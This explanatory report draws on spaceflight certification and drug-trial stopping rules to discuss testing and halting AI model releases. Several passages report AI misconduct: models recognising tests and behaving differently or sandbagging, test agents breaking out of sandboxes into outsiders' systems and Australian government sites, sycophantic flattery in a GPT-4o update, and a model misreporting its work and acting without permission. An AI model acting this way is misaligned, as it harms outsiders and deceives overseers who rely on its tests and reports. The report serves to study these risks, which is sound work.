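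NASA's hands-off approach can't fully explain why Starliner fared worse, because SpaceX worked under a similar fixed-price contract. NASA officials said in 2020 that they had watched SpaceX more closely because its methods were less familiar. The kind of fault also mattered, because a few thrusters that shut down and then work again are much easier to accept than an explosion on a test stand, which makes it clear that something is wrong and leaves wreckage to study.

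### Orion's heat shield

After Constellation ended, Orion became the capsule for Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme. It flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on Artemis I. Its heat shield is designed to char and wear away during re-entry. The shield protected the capsule, and officials said that astronauts would have been unharmed. But NASA's inspector general reported more than 100 places where the material had worn away differently than expected, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. Pieces had cracked and broken off.

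In December 2024, after two years' work, NASA announced that the shield had lost charred material because it was not porous enough, so gas built up inside it and cracked the charred layer. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, engineers examined samples of the recovered shield and exposed material to extreme heat in ground facilities. They also found that the more porous areas of the shield had not lost charred material in the same way.

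NASA then decided to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with a heat shield of the same material. NASA changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere, as Gizmodo reports, but did not make another uncrewed flight. Critics thought this was too risky. One of them, Pope, told Scientific American that the mission would probably end well, but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

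The astronauts returned safely in 2026. NASA's first inspections found much less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, consistent with the ground tests. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The crew's safe return is weak evidence against the critics, because a shield with a 5% chance of failing would still bring a crew home 95% of the time. The lower damage count is better evidence because engineers had predicted it under the new conditions. NASA had also identified what caused the earlier damage before it put people aboard, which it had not done for Starliner's thruster problems. On balance the decision looks defensible, though another uncrewed flight would have tested the same prediction without risking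 four lives.

*Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* notes that NASA will change the shield's design after this flight. The flight's result will therefore be less useful for later missions, and engineers will again have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Limits that widen with evidence

Changing the re-entry path is one way to fly a vehicle within narrower limits than its design allows. Aircraft have such limits on cockpit placards, which might give a maximum flying speed or wind speed. A limit can be set because of a known danger or because no one has tested beyond it. Engineers widen the limits when new tests support it.

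Constellation's managers considered this approach late in 2009 as a way to recover some of the lost test flights. Noriega and colleagues describe a plan for three flights, each certified only for its own route and equipment. The first would have tested the five-segment booster and a high-altitude abort. The second would have added a working upper stage and a partly equipped Orion in orbit. The third would have carried the first crew to the space station in a nearly complete production vehicle. Engineers would have used data from each flight to correct their models and widen the limits for the next.

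The plan saved money partly by omitting a large ground test, which would have shaken the assembled vehicle to measure how it vibrates. Supporters argued that a flight restricted to one tested profile did not need it. Opponents objected that engineers could not use flight data to separate the forces on the vehicle from its response to them, so they could not properly check the models they needed for widening the flight limits. They also argued that a cheaper "twang" test, which makes the structure vibrate gently, would reveal little about its behaviour under much stronger launch forces, because the response does not grow in proportion to the force.

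The managers never settled the argument, but the opponents had a good point. Flying safely within a narrow limit is evidence only about conditions within that limit. To widen it, engineers need either a tested model that predicts what happens beyond it or a further test there.

A more basic objection to the third flight was also that it would have been the first flight of a production vehicle in its full configuration. Its crew would therefore have been aboard for the first chance to discover problems no one had anticipated.

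### Signing off a flight

Human rating covers a system and its missions in general. Before each launch, NASA also certifies that the particular vehicle is ready. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) sets out what the company must show:

- It built, assembled and tested this vehicle within the approved limits.
- The mission stays within what NASA has certified the system to do.
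- The people supporting the mission have the necessary training and certification.
- Everything else is ready.

The company first makes its case, and NASA's commercial crew and space station programmes check the evidence. They can approve a variance where the vehicle falls short of a requirement. Managers from both programmes, along with technical and flight operations managers, then sign and recommend the flight to the agency's leaders, who give final approval. Under the plan, NASA must refuse certification if the system does not meet the requirements.

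NASA examines riskier parts more closely. For a low-risk part, its staff mainly review the company's work, but for riskier ones they may join the analysis or do their own. One question they use to set the level of scrutiny is whether a design has failed unexpectedly before. Starliner's thrusters clearly had, yet Isaacman wrote that NASA approved variances and agreed to fly the vehicle while the agency did not fully understand parts of its design and testing.

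Staff who disagree can file a formal dissent. They and the decision-maker write down the facts and their positions, and a more senior manager decides. If the objector is still not satisfied, the case can go up the hierarchy as far as the administrator. This process records the disagreement and makes someone senior answer it, but stopping a launch requires a separate power.

A formal procedure also works only if people feel able to use it. Several staff told investigators that the 2024 meetings on Starliner's return involved shouting, lobbying and hostility to opposing views. Some felt that NASA had to prove the craft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. This makes dissent hard, because proving the craft unsafe may require a test that nobody has run.

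## Testing an AI model before outsiders use it

An uncrewed test flight puts the complete vehicle through a real mission while keeping people off it. AI developers find it hard to do both. They can give a model artificial tasks, which nobody relies on but which make the test less realistic, or real work, which somebody may come to rely on. Four kinds of test balance realism and safety differently.

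| Test | What is realistic | What it leaves out | Who could still be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and red-team tests | The model itself | Real users, and often the tools and data it will work with | Almost nobody, if the model has no tools |
| Sandboxed agent tasks | Long work with tools | Real people and real consequences | Outsiders, if the sandbox leaks |
| Shadow mode | Requests from real users | The effects of the model's own actions | People whose private data the model reads |
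| Internal use | Real work with real consequences | Strangers and most deliberate misuse | Staff, customers and anyone the company's systems can reach |

### Benchmarks and red-team tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a red-team test, people or other models try to make the model being tested do something harmful. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and self-replication. Crossing a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, calls for stronger protections and controlled release. Crossing a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, calls for suspending development or release. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also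 crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

These results apply only to the models that were evaluated. In July 2025, none of the 18 models tested had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks, but less than a year later newer models were breaking into real organisations' computers during tests.

Benchmarks and red-team tests are the right way to check whether a model can help make a weapon, since waiting to learn this from public use would be reckless. They are less informative about the finished product, which may add filters, company documents and other software. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a product can pass its tests and later get worse because someone updated the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that methods for anticipating misuse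 are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its tools and the systems around it.

### Sandboxed agent tasks

In a sandbox, a developer can give the model a computer, files and a job that takes hours or days, with other models playing the customers and colleagues. This can reveal errors that build up over a long task. The developer can also stage situations that would be too dangerous to try with real people, such as a manager ordering an illegal payment, and repeat them hundreds of times with small changes.

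The main gap is that a simulated customer makes only the requests that its designers would think of or that the model playing the part would generate. A spacecraft's written specification likewise covers only what its designers thought of.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode applies the hospitals' silent mode to a general-purpose model. The new model receives copies of real requests while the old model continues to serve users. The developer records the new model's outputs, but no one acts on them. For single questions with text answers, this comes close to meeting the engineers' rule "test like you fly", and the model receives few cues that it is being tested.

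The method works less well for long tasks. If the new model would delete a folder that the old one kept, the files recorded after that step no longer reflect the new model's choices. If the new model has a 95% chance of matching the old one's choice at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they have made all the same choices is about 36% after 20 steps (0.95²⁰) and below 1% after 100. The developer could reset the new model to the old one's recorded state before every step, but then it would never have to deal with its own mistakes. Letting it continue in a copy of the customer's systems avoids this problem, but makes the exercise a sandbox test with a realistic starting point.

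In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a related method that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models whether such conversations came from a test or from real use. The answers depended on which model had written the original conversation, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A replayed conversation may therefore seem less natural to the new model than one in which it wrote all the replies.

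Shadow mode can also harm people's privacy, because the requests may contain medical details or business secrets. The model should have no live tools, since even a web search could send that information to someone else.

### Internal use

Internal use is closer to a crewed test flight. Like test pilots, employees can learn the risks beforehand and know what to watch for. But employees can pass a failure on to outsiders, for example by selling software that contains a flaw the model introduced.

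Companies may also give their own agents access to code and servers that they would never give to an outsider's agents. In drug-trial terms, this is a high dose given to a small cohort. If 500 employees each give agents 40 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 causes serious damage, the company can expect serious damage every five days on average. Internal use therefore needs its own low first dose and waiting time.

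### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a rocket engine, which burns the same way whether or not the flight is a test, AI models can often recognise when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. Models may also behave worse than usual in a test because nothing real seems to be at stake, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

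Li and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model, because a fixed set made some models look less capable than they were.

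They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real task. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model had the highest score within each company's range:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
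| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Age may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's lowest-scoring model was from its small Haiku line and its highest-scoring model was from its large Opus line. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 records and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

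Whether a model appears to recognise a test can also depend on what it is asked. GPT-5.4 usually recognised that certain programming and office tasks came from a test suite, but when asked what the tasks were for, it nearly always answered that they had a practical purpose.

These scores show what a model can do when asked. Other studies looked at whether models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in its written reasoning in up to a third of scheming test runs. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Li and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

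There is also evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. When researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere altered the internal activity linked to this recognition, the models behaved differently in safety tests.

A rough calculation shows how much a test could be weakened if models became better at recognising tests. It assumes that a model's ratings of tests and of real sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. For a recognition score of A, the centres of the curves are √2 × Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is about 1.0 standard deviations for a score of 0.76 and 1.73 for 0.89.

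Suppose the model misbehaves only when a session looks more real than 90% of real sessions do. It will misbehave in 300 of every 3,000 real sessions. With a score of 0.76, about 1.1% of tests look that real, so 3,000 tests would reveal about 34 cases. With a score of 0.89, the same number of tests would reveal only about four. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the model acts on every clue. But the scores could be too low, since nobody can be sure that the models answered honestly.

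### Showing that a test is relevant

The European Medicines Agency expects a company to show that its test animals are relevant to humans, which it can do by comparing the drug's target in both species, how tightly the drug binds to it, and how the cell responds. With TGN1412, monkeys matched humans on the first two points but not on the third. Similarly, a sandbox can have the same tools, files and instructions as a real office, yet the model can behave differently there because it recognises the test. A clean result in that case does not show that the model is safe, just as a NOAEL from a species that cannot respond to a drug does not show that the drug is safe for humans.

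A developer could check how well its tests predict real use by comparing an earlier model's test results with its record after release. If the tests predicted one failure in 1,000 tasks and users experienced one in 200, the tests understated the failure rate fivefold. The developer could also repeat the tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and publish a recognition score beside each safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend. Unlike a monkey's receptors, which stay the same from one drug to the next, each new AI model may recognise tests better than the last, so the developer would have to repeat these checks for every model.

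### Tests that reached outsiders

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It searched about 141,000 records and found that three models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

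*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model had entered a working database, another had published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and the third had scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet.

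*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed and Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model, so tests by independent evaluators can also put outsiders at risk.

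In all four cases Anthropic examined, the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards of released models. In the three July cases, they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat a customer's computers that they knew to be real. But a model that believes everything around it is simulated has little reason to hold back, so the incidents are strong evidence that a poorly isolated test environment is dangerous.

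The Australian case occurred even earlier in a model's development than internal use. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent accessed both public and non-public files on one of these sites, a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agents did not reach individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

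*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until September, when it wrote to a general email address. The company has apologised and promised money for the country's cyber defences.

### Protecting people under the flight path

An uncrewed rocket can still kill people on the ground. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B carrying a satellite veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count.

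Range safety means protecting people outside the vehicle. Before a launch, analysts calculate where debris could fall, and the authorities keep ships and aircraft out of those areas. Many rockets also carry a separate system that can end the flight if they leave their planned path. For each launch it licenses, the FAA limits the expected number of public deaths and serious injuries to 0.0001, whether or not a crew is aboard.

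An AI developer runs so many tests that it needs to set such a limit for the whole series. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. To have at most a 1% chance of any breach across 141,000 independent tests, a developer would need to keep the risk in each test below about 1 in 14 million (0.01/141,000).

In practice the tests are not independent, since one wrong setting can expose thousands of them at once. The same outside partner had built the environments involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Thousands of uneventful tests are therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is closed. Engineers should check the barrier before a model goes in, and use a separate system to detect outside connections and cut them off quickly. A rocket's controllers can see it leave its path within seconds, while OpenAI took about two months to discover the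 Australian breaches and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

### The European response

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

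Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A court might have to decide whether an accidental connection to the internet turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks that may stem from developing them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told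 Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Whatever the present law means, the broad exemption is poorly suited to agents that can reach outsiders. Drug law regulates trials long before a company may sell the drug, because trials can hurt people. Testing an AI model can also hurt people who, unlike trial participants, have not volunteered.

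### What each test can replace

Developers should, as far as possible, use benchmarks and red-team tests to check a model for dangerous knowledge instead of exposing it to outside users. These tests can miss knowledge the model has, so developers still need to choose the first outside users carefully.

Shadow mode can replace much of the first outside exposure when testing for ordinary mistakes in short tasks. If reviewers find no serious errors in 10,000 independent requests, and would have recognised any that occurred, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.03%. The reviewers still won't learn whether users would believe a wrong answer or act on it.

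Sandbox tests are a weaker substitute for real use than uncrewed flights are for crewed ones, because their settings are invented and models can recognise them. They are good for finding faults and setting the first limits on permissions and unsupervised work, but a clean result does not justify starting with looser limits. Internal use gives better evidence about long tasks, but it already exposes people to the model, so the developer should count internal users as the first cohort of the release.

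None of the four can replace use by strangers. A few dozen red-team testers will think of only a small share of what a million users will try, and employees seldom use their own company's model to attempt fraud. The first strangers to use a new model should therefore have few permissions, even if every earlier test went well.

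## Stopping rules, and who has the power to apply them

Giving a model few permissions limits the damage it can do to its first outside users, but somebody still has to notice the damage and halt the release. Drug companies must settle much of this before a trial begins. The European Medicines Agency wants unambiguous stopping rules, and dosing stops as soon as a trial meets one.

### The European rules

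The European Medicines Agency asks for stopping rules at five levels, though a company may use the same criteria for several of them. An AI developer could stop a release at similar levels.

| Level | Effect in a drug trial | Possible effect in an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A volunteer takes no more doses | One customer loses access |
| Cohort | The other members take no more doses | Everyone in the current stage loses access |
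| Escalation | No cohort takes a higher dose | Nobody gets new permissions |
| Next part | Repeated dosing does not begin | General access does not open |
| Whole trial | Dosing ends for good | The developer withdraws the model |

A trial with healthy volunteers must stop if one volunteer has a serious adverse reaction, or if two in the same cohort have severe reactions, even in different organs. A serious reaction is one that kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or causes lasting disability. "Severe" describes intensity, so a headache that keeps someone in bed for a day can be severe without being serious. Both kinds count if the drug is a possible cause, even without proof.

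Companies should also consider stopping rules for moderate reactions, for instance when several occur in the same person. Changes from a volunteer's own baseline matter too, even if the new reading is within the normal range. Researchers should compare the trial's preset exposure ceiling with the highest drug level in any one volunteer, because the average can stay below the ceiling even when one person absorbs far more of the drug than the others and exceeds it.

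Each rule must state whether the halt is temporary or final. After a temporary halt, researchers may resume without new approval only if their review reaches a conclusion already listed in the plan as grounds for restarting. Otherwise they need approval for an amended plan that justifies the dose and describes any extra monitoring. If a dose level met a stopping rule for escalation, they may not repeat it and may give another cohort only a lower or intermediate dose.

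### The Rennes trial

The agency adopted these rules in July 2017, a year and a half after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Its Portuguese developer, Bial, hoped to use it to treat nerve pain and other conditions, and hired the French company Biotrial to run the trial, the drug's first in humans.

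Ninety people took the drug between July 2015 and January 2016:

| Part of the trial | Doses | People given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Single doses | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg | 48 |
| With and without food | 40 mg | 12 |
| Daily for 10 days | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg | 24 |
| Daily, stopped after 6 days | 50 mg | 6 |

Each single-dose and repeated-dose cohort had six people on the drug and two on a placebo. The first dose was cautious, at about one four-hundredth of the level that had left animals unharmed. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by independent experts appointed by ANSM, the French medicines regulator, identifies the later doses as the problem. Animal studies had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but 5 mg blocked nearly all of it in the volunteers, and the last cohort took 50 mg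 every day.

The last increase was also the steepest in the repeated-dose part, multiplying the dose by two and a half where earlier increases had doubled it. Biotrial and Bial chose the 50 mg dose using blood measurements from the 10 mg cohort, without those from the 20 mg cohort. Bird and colleagues add that 50 mg a day was hard to justify after single doses of up to 100 mg unless the drug had a half-life of a day or less. But its half-life was long and increased with the dose.

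A possible warning had come when two volunteers on 10 mg a day each had blurred vision twice, for ten to thirty minutes at a time. The trial's safety committee judged this unrelated to the drug, and nobody on 20 mg reported it. Bird and colleagues cite a report in Le Figaro that a later brain scan showed one of the two had had a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial.

The 50 mg cohort began on January 6, 2016. d’Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquete sur des incidents graves*, their report for the French government's social affairs inspectorate, reconstructed what happened after the fifth dose:

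| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, January 10, about 9 a.m. | A volunteer reports a minor symptom that does not persist |
| About 11 a.m. | He has different minor symptoms, and an hour later reports none |
| About 6:30 p.m. | Other volunteers alert staff, and the duty doctor finds alarming signs |
| 8:23 p.m. | A senior doctor on call asks for his transfer to hospital |
| 9:28 p.m. | The hospital registers him |
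| Monday, January 11, 5:12 a.m. | He scores 14 out of 15 on a scale of consciousness |
| 7:30 a.m. | The hospital calls its neurologist back |
| 8 a.m. | Biotrial starts giving the rest of the cohort their sixth dose |
| About 9 a.m. | A Biotrial doctor telephones the hospital for news |
| 9:56 a.m. | His score has fallen to 8, the usual threshold for coma |

In its transfer letter, Biotrial had raised a possible link with the drug. During the night the hospital had asked whether the volunteer could return if his scan was normal, and Biotrial's duty doctor had refused because the company could not monitor him properly. The duty doctor told a colleague about the refusal at 7:55 a.m., five minutes before dosing began. Staff later explained that they had expected him back and that the hospital had not called, and one said that nobody had asked the question.

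Biotrial suspended dosing later on Monday. The man died on January 17. Four of the other five people on the drug developed symptoms, and the hospital admitted the fifth as a precaution. Two still had problems with coordination and memory when they went home.

The inspectors found three major failings. Biotrial did not find out how the man was before dosing the others. It did not tell the others what had happened, so they could not reconsider taking part. The companies did not tell the regulator until Thursday, January 14. Biotrial replied that no specific rule required its doctors to ask for news, that the hospital should have kept them informed, and that nothing medically significant emerged until after 9 a.m. This is a weak defence, because Biotrial already knew on Sunday evening that a healthy volunteer had become ill enough to need hospital care.

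### Which rule would have helped

The trial had stopping thresholds, but they were guidelines and covered only raising the dose. One required severe reactions of the same kind in at least four members of a cohort. Three others, for laboratory results, vital signs and heart tracings, required significant changes in at least six, which meant everyone in the cohort who was taking the drug. The plan had no threshold for a serious event and no rule for halting a cohort partway through.

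The current European rule, which halts dosing after one serious reaction, would have applied by 8:23 p.m. on Sunday, more than 11 hours before the sixth dose. The transfer to hospital would have triggered the halt without anyone needing to telephone the hospital. Five people would have avoided another 50 mg dose. They might still have fallen ill, since each had already taken 250 mg over five days, and Bird and colleagues report that a second volunteer had symptoms on Sunday.

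This rule would have come too late for the man who died, but an exposure ceiling could have protected him. If the companies had capped the dose at the amount needed to block the enzyme, as the European guidance now generally recommends for healthy volunteers, the trial would have stopped at around 5 mg. The agency now also expects companies to tell participants about an emerging safety problem before their next dose.

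### Setting a threshold for AI incidents

AI developers can count minor incidents, such as a model deleting a file that the user can restore. Suppose a developer accepts one such incident per 10,000 sessions, so it expects two in 20,000. Chance alone will sometimes produce more. If incidents are rare and independent, the probability of exactly k of them is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution. The probability of six or more is

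1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3 + 4/15) ≈ 1.7%

If the true rate is five times as high, the developer should expect ten incidents, and the same calculation gives a 93% chance of at least six.

| Stop at | False alarm, 2 expected | Catches a doubling | Catches a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 37% | 97% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 93% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 11% | 87% |
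| 8 | 0.1% | 5% | 78% |

A threshold of six incidents is reasonable for detecting a fivefold rise in the incident rate but poor for detecting a doubling. Detecting smaller changes takes more data. With 100,000 sessions, stopping at 18 incidents gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time and catches a doubling 70% of the time.

Like the rule of three, this calculation is unreliable when one customer's sessions tend to fail together. The developer can allow for this by counting affected customers instead of incidents, provided it also adjusts the expected number to match.

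### Why repeated looks need correction

A developer will probably run this check more than once. If it examines a new batch of 20,000 sessions each week and stops at six incidents, a model with an acceptable incident rate has a 1.7% chance of a false alarm every week. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0166)¹⁰, or about 15%, over ten weeks and 58% over a year.

The same problem arises when a developer repeatedly checks the total number of incidents against a threshold that rises with the number of sessions. Suppose it will stop if there have been at least three incidents after 5,000 sessions, four after 10,000, five after 15,000 or six after 20,000. Each check has less than a 2% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across all four is about 4%.

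The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the total near 1.7% over ten weekly batches, the developer can allow each batch a rate of about 0.17%, which means stopping at eight incidents. The developer then has only a 78% chance of catching a fivefold rise in its first week, though the chance reaches 95% by the end of the second.

Watching a single batch continuously needs no statistical correction if the threshold stays at six, because the count can't go down and a batch that reaches six early would also have reached six by the end. So the developer should stop at the sixth incident rather than wait for the batch to finish. At five times the expected rate, the sixth incident occurs after about 12,000 sessions on average.

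Repeated testing can also let a dangerous model through. A model with a fivefold incident rate has about a 7% chance of passing one batch. If the developer tries another batch after each failure, the chance of passing at least one of three is 19%. The European ban on repeating a dose that triggered a stop prevents this in drug trials. An AI developer may have fixed the fault between batches, but the altered model is new in some respects, so it too should resume at a lower exposure.

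How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how much disruption each one causes. Weekly checks with a threshold of six would produce an average of 0.9 false alarms a year. If each caused a three-day pause, the developer would lose an average of 2.7 days a year. That loss is small enough to justify a low threshold for temporary halts, but permanently withdrawing a model requires stronger evidence.

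### Harms that should stop a release after one event

For the most serious harms, a single event can be enough to justify stopping under the same statistical standard. If a developer accepts a harm only once in ten million sessions, it should expect 0.002 cases in 20,000 sessions. At that rate, there is only a 0.2% chance of seeing a case, so one case is stronger evidence of a problem than six minor incidents.

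In an early stage, one confirmed case of any of these should halt the release:

- Someone dies or needs hospital treatment, and the model's advice or actions are a possible cause.
- The model gives a user substantial help towards a weapon that could kill many people.
- The model enters an outsider's computer systems without permission.
- The model disables or evades its monitoring.
- The model causes a large loss that nobody can reverse, such as destroying a company's only copy of its records.

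Evading monitoring should be on the list of events that stop a release, even if it causes no other harm, because the developer can then no longer trust its counts of the other events.

The rule on deaths and injuries has to change as a model gains users. In a stage with 1,000 users, a death with a possible link to the model is rare enough to justify a halt. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Thousands of people in a group that large die every week for unrelated reasons, and some will have asked a chatbot about their symptoms. If every possible link required a halt, the release would never resume. One such death should instead prompt an immediate investigation and perhaps the suspension of a feature, and the developer needs to compare rates before deciding on anything broader. Break-ins and disabled monitoring have no similar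 background rate of unrelated cases, so one case should still be enough for a halt.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before the launch. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

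OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later said this was "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but users' approval was a poor measure of this fault. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users were therefore likely to say they liked the result, so a stopping rule that counted complaints might have missed the problem. The testers' unease was better evidence, though nobody could quantify it. A developer could use such evidence by letting any tester's written objection hold up a launch until a named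 manager answers it.

Exposure also rose too quickly. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of users until Monday, at most about 5 million people a week would have used it instead of up to 500 million. That would have helped only if the company had also looked for sycophancy during those days. OpenAI has since promised to test for it, run an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

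### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at an earlier point. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and that it carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better at completing difficult tasks without human help. This is a bad combination, because people who leave a model to work alone depend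 on its account of what it did.

The rule "no worse than the last model" is easy to write in advance, but it may be too weak for a more capable model. If people give the new model five times as much unsupervised work, the same rate of dishonesty will produce about five times as many false reports.

The decision is good evidence that a company can halt a product shortly before launch. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Both times, however, OpenAI judged its own models by its own standards, which it could apply differently under more commercial pressure.

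### Who can stop a drug trial

A volunteer can leave a drug trial at any time, the doctor in charge can halt dosing, the company can end the trial, and the regulator can suspend it. A safety review committee also examines the results at set points, and the trial may not proceed until the committee has put its conclusions in writing. The European Medicines Agency wants the trial plan to state who sits on the committee, what they may decide and how they are connected to the company.

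The agency asks companies to consider including independent experts but does not require it. Bird and colleagues note that phase 1 safety committees, unlike those in later phases, need no independent members. The Rennes committee belonged to Bial and Biotrial, the companies that wanted the trial to continue. Bird and colleagues suggest considering a written charter setting out a committee's independent membership and responsibilities.

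Formal independence can also weaken over time. The ethics committee that approved the Rennes trial was separate from Biotrial, but 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed from 2013 to 2015 came from Biotrial. The committee's website also directed would-be volunteers to the company. d’Autume and Duhamel thought this close relationship could dull the committee's vigilance. French lawmakers have since chosen to assign trials to ethics committees at random.

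### Who can stop an AI release

AI companies describe their stopping rules in safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most had no executive specifically responsible for risk, although Anthropic described such a role in detail.

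These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. On governance, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so the low scores do not mean that better arrangements are impractical.

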